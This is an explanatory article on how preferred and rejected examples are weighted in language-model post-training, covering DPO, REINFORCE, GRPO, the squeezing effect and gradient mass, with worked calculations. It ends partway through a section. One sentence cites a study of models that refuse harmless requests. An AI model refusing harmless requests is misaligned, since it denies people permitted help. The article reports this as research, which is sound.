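# Why studies disagree on weighting preferred and rejected examples in alignment training

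## How models learn from preferred and rejected examples, and what weighting can mean

Most of a large language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. The model completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to discuss gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

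After pretraining, developers train the model further in a phase called post-training. Lambert divides it into supervised fine-tuning on good answers, preference fine-tuning on human judgements of answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check marks the model's own answers right or wrong. Supervised fine-tuning uses only examples of what to do, while the other two add examples of what to avoid. Researchers disagree about how much each kind of example contributes, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because different papers use the word "weight" for different quantities.

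### Responses as probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Researchers borrow a term from reinforcement learning and call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. In the notation of Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

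$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $T$ for the number of tokens. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about seven in ten billion. Training code therefore uses the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For this response, the log-probability is about −21. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and log-probabilities have no lower limit.

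Training changes the parameters in small steps. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. A positive update moves the parameters along this gradient, and a negative update against it. Every method described here is a rule for choosing responses and deciding how far to move along or against their gradients.

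Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the simplest rule: take a response that someone considers good and raise its log-probability. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

averaged over the dataset. It has a floor at zero. Turning the sign round gives a method for unlearning a response, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, point out what goes missing when one does so. The reversed loss has no floor, since a log-probability can fall for ever, and it names no response that should take the place of the bad one. Methods that use negative examples therefore usually pair them with positive ones, or include some brake on the penalty.

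### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, of which a person or another model has judged one better. The older way of using such pairs was to fit a separate reward model to the judgements and then train the policy by reinforcement learning to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate model. Their method, DPO, minimises

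$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the starting model. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference. Each term inside the bracket is $\beta$ times the change in a response's log-probability since training began. Rafailov and colleagues treat that quantity as an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta$, so the bracket is the margin by which the model ranks the preferred response above the rejected one.

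The gradient shows what a step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_l)-\hat r_\theta(y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Since training moves against this gradient, it pushes the preferred log-probability up and the rejected one down, with the same multiplier on both. The multiplier depends on how badly the model ranks the pair. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 0 and the $\sigma$ factor is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference. Once the gap between the two log-probabilities has widened by 20, the margin is 2 and the factor has dropped to 0.12. If the gap instead moves 20 in the wrong direction, the factor rises to 0.88. The factor therefore shrinks the update as the model ranks the pair better. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without it can make the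 model degenerate.

Even when training weights the preferred and rejected responses equally, their log-probabilities can change by different amounts, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. The loss is the same whether the preferred response gains 5 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 15, or the preferred response loses 10 and the rejected one loses 30. According to Lambert, DPO training often lowers both.

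### Rewards, baselines and advantages

Reinforcement learning starts from answers that the model has just written. The model samples an answer, a scorer returns a reward $r$, and the update follows the policy gradient:

$$g=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad A(y)=r(y)-b$$

The signed number $A$ is the advantage. A positive advantage reinforces the answer and a negative one penalises it. The baseline $b$ is the level that separates positive advantages from negative ones. The rule goes back to Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992.

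Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are right. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus a baseline. If the baseline is 0, right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the update only reinforces right answers. If the baseline is 1, right answers have an advantage of 0 and wrong ones −1, so the update only penalises wrong answers. If the baseline is the mean reward, each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the total weight is 1.5 on each side. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls the total weight on successes the positive gradient mass and the total on failures the negative gradient mass, both averaged over samples, and treats equality between them as the default.

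Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward can turn a method that never penalises answers into one that never rewards them. But the average update stays the same with any baseline that does not depend on the particular answer, so trainers usually choose one that makes the estimate less noisy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, samples a group of answers to one prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It divides each reward's difference from that baseline by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in the example above each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the answers are all right or all wrong, their rewards are the same and the group produces no update.

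### Where the answers come from

Zhao and colleagues define on-policy learning as training a model on answers just sampled from its current version. In off-policy learning, the answers come from a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. This differs slightly from the older distinction between online and offline learning, which concerns whether the dataset grows during training or stays fixed.

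SFT and DPO in their usual forms are off-policy. Rafailov and colleagues' outline of DPO samples both responses from the reference model, so the pairs match the policy at the first step but go out of date as the policy changes. Policy-gradient methods are derived as on-policy but, Lambert notes, are slightly off-policy in most real systems. Engineers take several gradient steps on one batch of answers, or generate the answers on machines whose copy of the model lags behind. The difference matters for the balance between the two signals because the baseline can be chosen freely only on-policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that when the answers come from an older version of the model or another source, the baseline changes the average update.

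### Entropy and pass@k

Two measurements recur in the experiments. Entropy describes how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards can drive entropy so low that the model keeps choosing among a handful of tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) and other work call this entropy collapse. Entropy is a doubtful measure of the variety of a model's reasoning, though researchers often use it as one and *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls it a direct proxy. Across the training runs of Decugis and colleagues, higher entropy went with less diverse output.

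Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. If problem $x$ has solve rate $p_x$, the expected pass@k is the average of $1-(1-p_x)^k$ over problems. For example, on a test of two problems, each with a solve rate of 0.3, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@10 is 0.97. If training raises one solve rate to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0, pass@1 rises to 0.45 but pass@10 falls to 0.50. Two studies of the same model could therefore disagree about whether training helped if one measured pass@1 and the other pass@10.

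The gap between the two can be wide. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early programming model, on 164 problems. It solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. They also warned that putting a measured solve rate into the formula above gives a biased estimate of pass@k. The estimator now in common use draws $n$ samples, counts the $c$ correct ones, and takes $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that $k$ of those samples picked at random include at least one correct one.

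### Four meanings of weight

Researchers who write that negative examples should have more weight, or that preferred responses matter most, may have any of four quantities in mind.

In the simplest sense of weighting, an example's weight is the coefficient in the loss that multiplies its gradient. In a policy-gradient method, this coefficient is the advantage. In DPO, the two responses in a pair share one coefficient. *KTO* (2024) introduced a preference method for single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. The method has a separate coefficient for each label, so a trainer can raise one without changing the other.

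A response's quality, meaning its score from a judge or benchmark, is a separate matter and need not appear in the loss. At the first step, standard DPO gives the same coefficient to a pair of answers scored 9 and 8 as to a pair scored 3 and 2. The answers' quality affects only what the model ends up imitating and avoiding.

Weighting can also mean changing the number of examples, which the KTO experiments separate from the coefficient. In one experiment, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones, and the trained Llama-7B model could still match or beat its DPO counterpart. Ten examples with a coefficient of 1 may add as much to the loss as one example with a coefficient of 10, but the ten can contain ten different mistakes.

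The last quantity is the size of the resulting change in the model. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) measures it as accuracy gained per training example, and finds that during a critical phase of training, negative examples brought much larger gains than SFT on positive ones. Other papers measure it in probabilities, where the choice of unit can reverse the answer. *3D-Properties* (2024) takes the slope of the DPO loss with respect to each response's raw probability. The ratio of the rejected response's slope to the preferred response's slope equals the preferred probability divided by the rejected probability, so the rejected response's slope becomes relatively steeper as that response becomes rare. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) bases a similar argument on the ratio between the preferred response's rise and the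 rejected response's fall. However, a steep slope does not necessarily mean a large change in probability, because a fixed change in the log-probability of an already rare response hardly moves its raw probability.

An invented pair shows how far the four can diverge. A model must explain in a few words why the sky is blue, and judges mark answers out of ten. The preferred response, "scattered light", gets 6 marks, the rejected one, "it reflects the sea", gets 2, and the model's answers to this prompt average 7. The model gives the preferred response with probability 0.02 and the rejected one with probability 0.20. The trainer sets the coefficient at 2 for preferred responses and 1 for rejected ones. The dataset contains nine other wrong answers to this prompt and no other good ones. Suppose one training step on the pair raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 0.4 and lowers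 that of the rejected one by 0.2.

| Sense of weight | Preferred response | Rejected response | Heavier side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in the loss | 2 | 1 | Preferred |
| Quality | 6 marks, against the model's average of 7 | 2 marks | Depends on the comparison |
| Number of examples | 1 | 10 | Rejected |
| Change in raw probability | 0.020 to 0.030 | 0.200 to 0.164 | Rejected |

The preferred response is worse than what the model already writes, so SFT on it would probably do harm, but it is still four marks better than the rejected response it is compared with. The last row is no more stable, because in relative terms the preferred response moves further: its probability rises by 49%, while that of the rejected response falls by 18%. The rejected response also loses 2.6 percentage points more than the preferred one gains, and that difference goes entirely to answers outside the pair.

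Published results conflict on which examples matter most and how to weight them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising wrong answers alone can be enough to improve a model, but *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that training only on correct answers or only on wrong ones damages some starting models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the quality of the preferred response matters most, while *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a difference in quality between the two responses can be enough to improve a model even when both are weak. Zhu and colleagues advise giving penalties a larger coefficient than rewards, while a method by Arnal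 and colleagues, analysed in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), gives penalties a smaller one when the answers come from an older model.

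## What one update on a good or bad example does to probabilities

Whether to weight a penalty more or less heavily than a reward depends partly on how each changes the probabilities of outputs it isn't applied to. For a single token, a short calculation shows these changes.

### The softmax gradient

At each position a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

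$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \log p_y=z_y-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

To see how the log-probability of token $y$ responds to each logit, differentiate the expression on the right. The term $z_y$ contributes 1 for the token's own logit and 0 for the others. The derivative of the logarithm of the sum with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i}=\begin{cases}1-p_y & \text{if } i=y\\ -p_i & \text{if } i\neq y\end{cases}$$

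A positive update on $y$ raises its logit by the step size times $1-p_y$ and lowers every other token's logit by the step size times that token's probability. A negative update reverses the signs.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and the step size is 1. Penalising A lowers its logit by 0.40 and raises the others by 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. Adding $d$ to a logit multiplies the token's probability by $e^d$ before normalisation, so the four values become 0.402, 0.405, 0.098 and 0.010. Dividing by their sum, 0.916, gives the second row of the table. The other rows are calculated the same way.

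| Update | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.010 | 0.93 |
| Penalise A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 1.01 |
| Penalise B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.64 |
| Penalise D | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.79 |
| Reinforce A | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.008 | 0.76 |
| Reinforce D | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 1.10 |

Penalising A spreads probability over the alternatives, while penalising D concentrates it on A. When D is penalised, A gains 0.08, but less than 0.01 of that comes from D. The rest comes from B and C, which were not penalised. This happens because penalising one token raises the logit of each other token by that other token's probability. A's logit rises by 0.60, B's by 0.30 and C's by 0.09, and under softmax a token loses probability if its logit rises by less than the average.

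For small steps the condition is exact. When training penalises $y$, another token $i$ gains only if

$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_y$$

In the example, the sum of squares is 0.458. Penalising A puts the threshold below zero, so every other token gains. Penalising D puts it at 0.448, so only A gains. The most likely token's probability is never smaller than the sum of squares, so a small penalty on the model's first choice never takes probability from the alternatives. Penalising a common error that is not the first choice can do so. The model would write B almost one time in three, but penalising it puts the threshold at 0.158 and produces the most concentrated distribution in the table.

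Even penalising A shifts probability disproportionately to the most likely alternatives. B held 75% of the probability outside A, but it gains 88% of the probability that A loses.

Zhu and colleagues use nearly the same gradient to explain why training on penalties alone kept their models' answers varied. In their account, a penalty moves probability to other plausible tokens, guided by the probabilities the model already assigns. However, their loss uses the token's probability instead of its logarithm, which multiplies every logit change by $p_y$. A penalty on D therefore moves the logits only a hundredth as far, and the distribution hardly changes. Their account fits errors that the model often makes, but it explains little about how a full-sized penalty affects an answer that the model would almost never give.

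### A loss without a floor or a target

The SFT loss has a lower bound but its reversal does not, and the size of the updates reflects this difference. In both cases, the gradient on the token's logit has magnitude $1-p_y$. This shrinks toward 0 as a reinforced token's probability approaches 1, but grows toward its maximum of 1 as a penalised token's probability approaches 0.

Reinforcing A five times raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.90. Penalising D five times instead raises A to 0.97, even though no example marked A as good. One reinforcement of A raises its probability more than one penalty on D does, but by the third update the penalties have raised it more. After five penalties, D has a probability of about two in a million, and a sixth would still push it down as hard as before.

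Penalising a token lowers its probability without specifying which token should replace it, so the freed probability goes to the tokens the model already favours. The penalty has a similar effect to rewarding the right token if the model already favours that token, but it strengthens a bad habit if the model favours a wrong one. Whether the same negative example improves or damages the model therefore depends partly on the starting model.

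### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, gave the concentrating behaviour its name, the squeezing effect. They begin with a general account of how one training step on an input $x_u$ changes a model's predictions for another input $x_o$:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)$$

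Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The term $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which for SFT is the softmax gradient above with its sign reversed. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a step on one input moves the logits for another. The term $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with handwritten digits. Training a network to recognise a 4 also raises its probability of answering "4" when it sees a 9, because the two look alike.

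For a single prediction with a trainable last layer and fixed features beneath it, they prove that a penalty always lowers the penalised output and raises the most likely of the other outputs. They add three trends without general proofs. Likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, and this effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the penalised output is already improbable. In that last case, they say, the most likely output gains more and the others lose more. The four-token example fits the claim about losses, since C falls further when the penalty lands on D than when it lands on B. It does not fit the claim about gains, since A gains more from the penalty on B, which has far more probability to lose.

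In a simulation with 50 classes, the effect of penalising one class also depended on the model's starting probabilities. When all the classes were about equally likely, penalising one spread its probability evenly over the rest. Ren and Sutherland then set up a model that was confident in classes 5 to 11. Penalising class 11, the most likely, moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Penalising class 42, which had a probability of about one in 100,000, raised the probability of class 11 and lowered all the others, including classes 6, 9 and 10. The effect was more obvious with 1,000 classes, and language models commonly choose among more than 50,000 tokens.

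DPO as most people use it is prone to squeezing because the rejected responses often come from a person or another model, so the policy may give them low probability even before training starts. To look for squeezing in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion, using 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many responses besides the preferred and rejected ones, including ChatGPT rephrasings, answers to other prompts and strings of random words.

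During SFT, the probability of the preferred response rose steadily. The probability of its rephrasings rose at first and fell later, while that of the random strings fell throughout. During DPO, the probability of the rejected response fell fastest, but after several updates the probabilities of the preferred response, its rephrasings, the answers to other prompts and the random strings fell too. This fall in the probability of preferred responses is now known as likelihood displacement. Rival explanations for it are based on how similar the preferred and rejected responses are.

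Since probabilities must sum to one, other tokens had to become more likely. Ren and Sutherland found them by feeding the model the preferred response and recording the probability of the most likely next token at each position. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, an epoch being one pass through the data. SFT had raised the preferred response only from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens are identified afresh at every measurement, so the increase means that the distribution at each position became more peaked. It does not identify a sentence that the model had become likely to write, and the tokens may not even form a grammatical sentence. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such peaks explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

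When SFT and DPO used the same learning rate, longer SFT made the probabilities of the tracked responses fall faster once DPO began. The theory predicts this, because longer SFT makes the model's output distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely.

They then tried to prevent the squeeze by running SFT on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before running DPO, which seems counterintuitive. The extra SFT makes the rejected responses probable, so the later penalties fall on a peak of the distribution. In the Qwen1.5 1.8B model, the favourites' log-probability dropped when DPO began and ended lower than under ordinary training. Two AI judges compared answers to about 1,000 test prompts from Anthropic-HH. The table gives the share of comparisons that the altered method won against ordinary SFT followed by the same amount of DPO.

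| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The order of events supports the explanation. Training on worse answers made the model slightly worse, as one would expect, and the advantage appeared only after DPO. But the result comes from one small model and one dataset, and chance could explain the difference between Claude's figure after two epochs and an even split. Ren and Sutherland also left degenerate answers out of the comparison, although squeezing should produce such failures. Ordinary DPO still improved the model despite squeezing. After four epochs, the ordinary model beat its pre-DPO version in 67% of GPT-3.5's comparisons and 64% of Claude's.

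### Why pairing does not remove the squeeze

DPO never applies a penalty alone, and pairing ought to help. Suppose that a model reinforces $y^+$ and penalises $y^-$ with equal force after exactly the same text. Write $e_y$ for the list of numbers with a 1 at token $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The combined change in the logits is

$$(e_{y^+}-p)-(e_{y^-}-p)=e_{y^+}-e_{y^-}$$

The probabilities $p$, which caused the squeeze, have cancelled out. In the four-token example, reinforcing B while penalising D gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.54, 0.06 and 0.002, so the token that was most likely before the update loses probability.

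Ren (2025) acknowledges this cancellation in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the earlier work, and asks why DPO squeezes anyway. The changes cancel only when the preceding text is identical. If one response begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", every token after they diverge has a different context, so the changes no longer cancel. The remaining differences can accumulate over long responses and many steps, which Ren sums up as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite".

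To test this, Ren built a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it, and trained it on sequences of tokens drawn at random. Positive updates alone flattened the predictions, while equal positive and negative updates on separate random sequences made them more peaked. The flattening is largely due to the design, since uniformly random targets pull any model towards a uniform distribution, whereas repeatedly reinforcing one answer would sharpen it. The peaking is harder to attribute to the design, because both kinds of sequence came from the same source and the data therefore contained no consistent preference.

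The thesis also extends the argument across prompts. Penalizing the rejected response to one prompt only weakly affects the preferred response to another, but Ren argues that these effects, summed over thousands of pairs, can outweigh the direct reward that a preferred response receives. Ren and colleagues have applied a similar analysis to GRPO, where penalizing tokens in wrong answers can hold back the probability of similar tokens in right ones.

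DPO's shrinking multiplier does make its updates smaller. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, argues that this happens too late. The rejected response may already be very unlikely when the multiplier is still at 40% of its starting value.

Their remedy weakens the penalty according to the rejected response's own probability. They multiply the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by

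$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l)-\ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the response's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ marks the level below which an answer counts as too easy to be worth penalising, and $\tau$ sets how sharp the cut-off is. With $\tau=1$, a response 2 below the floor keeps 12% of its weight and one 2 above keeps 88%.

On the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary DPO left the score on MMBench, a test of image understanding, at the starting model's 84.9. SFT reached 86.2 and the modified method 89.6, averaged over five runs. The modified method also changes the SFT stage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weight, though Zhang and colleagues report that the weight was the main source of the gain when they tested the method with parts removed. They also say that a term added to the SFT stage keeps rejected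 answers from becoming too improbable, but the formula penalises those answers when they are too probable. If the code follows the formula, this stage does the opposite of Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which is to make rejected answers more likely first, so its success is not evidence for that remedy.

### What one step leaves out

Training changes logits through parameters that all prompts share, whereas the four-token calculation changes them directly. If only the last layer is trained, a step in one context changes the logits in another by the same pattern, scaled by how similar the model's internal features are for the two contexts. Suppose this similarity is half a context's similarity to itself, and the four tokens have probabilities 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 in the second context. Penalising D in the first context then raises A in the second from 0.10 to 0.12, even though A was not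 the most likely token there. When the lower layers are trained too, the similarities can change. Ren and Sutherland assume that relative influences stay fairly stable, and they checked this in their experiments, but their proof does not cover the changes. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, while the Adam optimiser, which most developers use, can move unsampled tokens differently.

Length adds a separate difficulty because Zhu and colleagues give every token in an answer the same reward. If a wrong answer of 200 tokens contains a single mistake, the penalty also falls on the 199 reasonable tokens. It will spread probability out where the token was the model's first choice and concentrate it where the token was a distant third. Researchers often simplify the problem by looking at one position. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same decomposition to study models that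 refuse harmless requests, and analyzes only the first token of the response. This suits refusals, which are often recognizable from the start, better than it would suit a long proof.

Repeating a penalty can reverse its effect on entropy. Penalising A once, when it was the most likely token, raised the entropy from 0.93 to 1.01. Penalising it twice more lowers the entropy to 0.92 and then 0.59, at which point B has a probability of 0.83 and C has begun to lose probability. The later penalties concentrate probability because A has become unlikely, so the effect of negative examples can change within one training run. On-policy sampling slows this change, since a model that gives A a probability of 0.07 writes it in only 7% of its samples. A fixed dataset presents the same rejected answer in every epoch, however rarely the model would still write it.

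## Why the two signals should agree on average in reinforcement learning

Penalising one wrong answer can make other wrong answers more likely, along with the right one. In reinforcement learning, however, the model writes its own answers, so each mistake is penalised as often as the model makes it. These side effects cancel when averaged over newly generated answers that a check marks right or wrong. On average, rewarding only the right answers therefore changes the model in exactly the same way as penalising only the wrong ones. If experiments find a large difference between the two, the cause must be something this average leaves out.

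### Deriving the equality

Take one prompt with solve rate $p$, and write $q=1-p$. The gradient of an answer's log-probability, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is known as its score. Averaged over everything the model might write, the score is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

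Let $\nabla_S$ be the mean score of the successes and $\nabla_F$ that of the failures. Successes make up a share $p$ of the answers and failures a share $q$, so

$$p\,\nabla_S+q\,\nabla_F=0,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad p\,\nabla_S=-q\,\nabla_F=\nabla_\theta\,p$$

Taking the same sum over only the right answers gives the last step. The left side is the average update from rewarding successes by 1, and the middle is the average update from penalising failures by 1. Both average updates raise the solve rate as steeply as possible, because any probability taken from wrong answers must be added to right ones.

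With $p=0.25$, the mean score of a success is three times as large as the mean score of a failure and points the opposite way, but failures are three times as common. Suppose the model has one right answer and two wrong ones, each a single token. The table gives each answer's push on each logit, multiplied by how often the model writes that answer.

| | Right answer | Common mistake | Rarer mistake |
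|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Reward the right answer | +0.188 | −0.113 | −0.075 |
| Penalise the common mistake | +0.113 | −0.248 | +0.135 |
| Penalise the rarer mistake | +0.075 | +0.135 | −0.210 |
| Both penalties together | +0.188 | −0.113 | −0.075 |

Penalising the rarer mistake raises the probability of the common mistake more than that of the right answer, which is the squeezing effect. But the model makes the common mistake more often, and the penalties on that mistake more than undo its increase in probability.

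The two losses that Zhu and colleagues compared show this agreement without any gradient calculation. If $p$ is the probability of success, the loss for rewarding successes is $-p$ and the loss for penalising failures is $1-p$, so they differ only by a constant. Yet in their experiments, training only on successes reduced pass@k at large $k$, while training only on failures did not.

Mixing the signals changes little. If successes have weight $\lambda$ and failures have weight 1, the average update is

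$$\lambda\,p\,\nabla_S-q\,\nabla_F=(1+\lambda)\,\nabla_\theta\,p$$

Equal weights multiply the average gradient by 2, while the $\lambda=0.1$ that Zhu and colleagues recommend multiplies it by 1.1. With plain gradient steps, their method should therefore behave like ordinary REINFORCE with the learning rate cut by 45%. With Adam, this difference should almost vanish because Adam divides out the overall size of the gradient. *GRPO-QPS* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for quantum sampling, notes that when gradients are exactly proportional, the Adam steps differ only because of a small constant in the formula.

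*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) extends the result to weights that depend on how many of the other sampled answers are right. For any such rule, the average update depends only on the difference between the signed weights of a success and a failure, so raising or lowering both weights by the same amount doesn't change the average update.

The result holds only when the reward has just two possible values. With graded rewards, subtracting a baseline still doesn't change the average update, but dividing by the standard deviation can. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example with three possible actions in which that division changes the average update's direction.

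### Gradient mass

Decugis and colleagues use the equality to sort published methods. If a method gives each success the weight $w_S$ and each failure the penalty $w_F$, its average update on a prompt is

$$g=m_S\nabla_S-m_F\nabla_F,\qquad m_S=w_S\,p,\qquad m_F=w_F\,q$$

where $m_S$ is the positive gradient mass and $m_F$ the negative. Substituting the equality gives $g=(w_S+w_F)\,\nabla_\theta p$. They call the sum of the weights $c$ and write the advantage as $c\,(r-b)$, so that $w_S=c(1-b)$ and $w_F=cb$. The factor $c$ sets how much a prompt counts, and the baseline $b$ splits that amount between reward and penalty. Only $c$ affects the average update.

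The two choices vary across four methods from the comparison. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. MaxRL divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation.

| Method | Positive mass | Negative mass | Prompt weight $c$ | Objective | Masses at $p=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, rewards 1 and 0 | $p$ | $0$ | $1$ | $p$ | 0.25 and 0 |
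| Dr. GRPO | $pq$ | $pq$ | $1$ | $p$ | 0.19 and 0.19 |
| GRPO | $\sqrt{pq}$ | $\sqrt{pq}$ | $1/\sqrt{pq}$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 0.43 and 0.43 |
| MaxRL | $q$ | $q$ | $1/p$ | $\log p$ | 0.75 and 0.75 |

On average, each method raises some function of the solve rate. This function is the method's objective, and $c$ is its slope. REINFORCE and Dr. GRPO have the same objective despite very different sign balances. GRPO and MaxRL are as balanced as Dr. GRPO, but at $p=0.25$ they give the prompt 2.3 and 4 times as much weight. Davis and Recht point out that all these objectives have the same optimum, a model that always answers every prompt correctly. The choice of $c$ still matters because real models don't reach that optimum and because prompts compete for the same parameters.

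The effects of sign and prompt weight are easy to confuse in an experiment. Dropping the failures from Dr. GRPO leaves $w_S=q$ and $w_F=0$, so $c$ falls from 1 to $q$. Dropping the successes leaves $c=p$. The success-only version gives a prompt with a 10% solve rate nine times the weight of one with a 90% solve rate, and the failure-only version does the reverse. Any difference in results could therefore come from the prompt weights rather than the sign.

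Decugis and colleagues designed AsymGRPO to vary the sign alone. It divides the penalties in Dr. GRPO by a constant $\delta$, which keeps the ratio of the masses the same for every prompt but changes the prompt weight to $q+p/\delta$. With $\delta=0.5$, the weight is 1.1 for a prompt with a 10% solve rate and 1.9 for one with a 90% solve rate. As they say, the change only rescales the average update on a single prompt, but over a batch it gives easy prompts more weight.

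### Weighting prompts by difficulty

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, varied the prompt weight deliberately. They write each update as an effective weight times the difference $\nabla_S-\nabla_F$. For GRPO, this weight is $\sqrt{pq}$, which is greatest for prompts the model solves half the time. Their Linear-R method uses $1-p$, which is greatest for prompts the model hardly ever solves.

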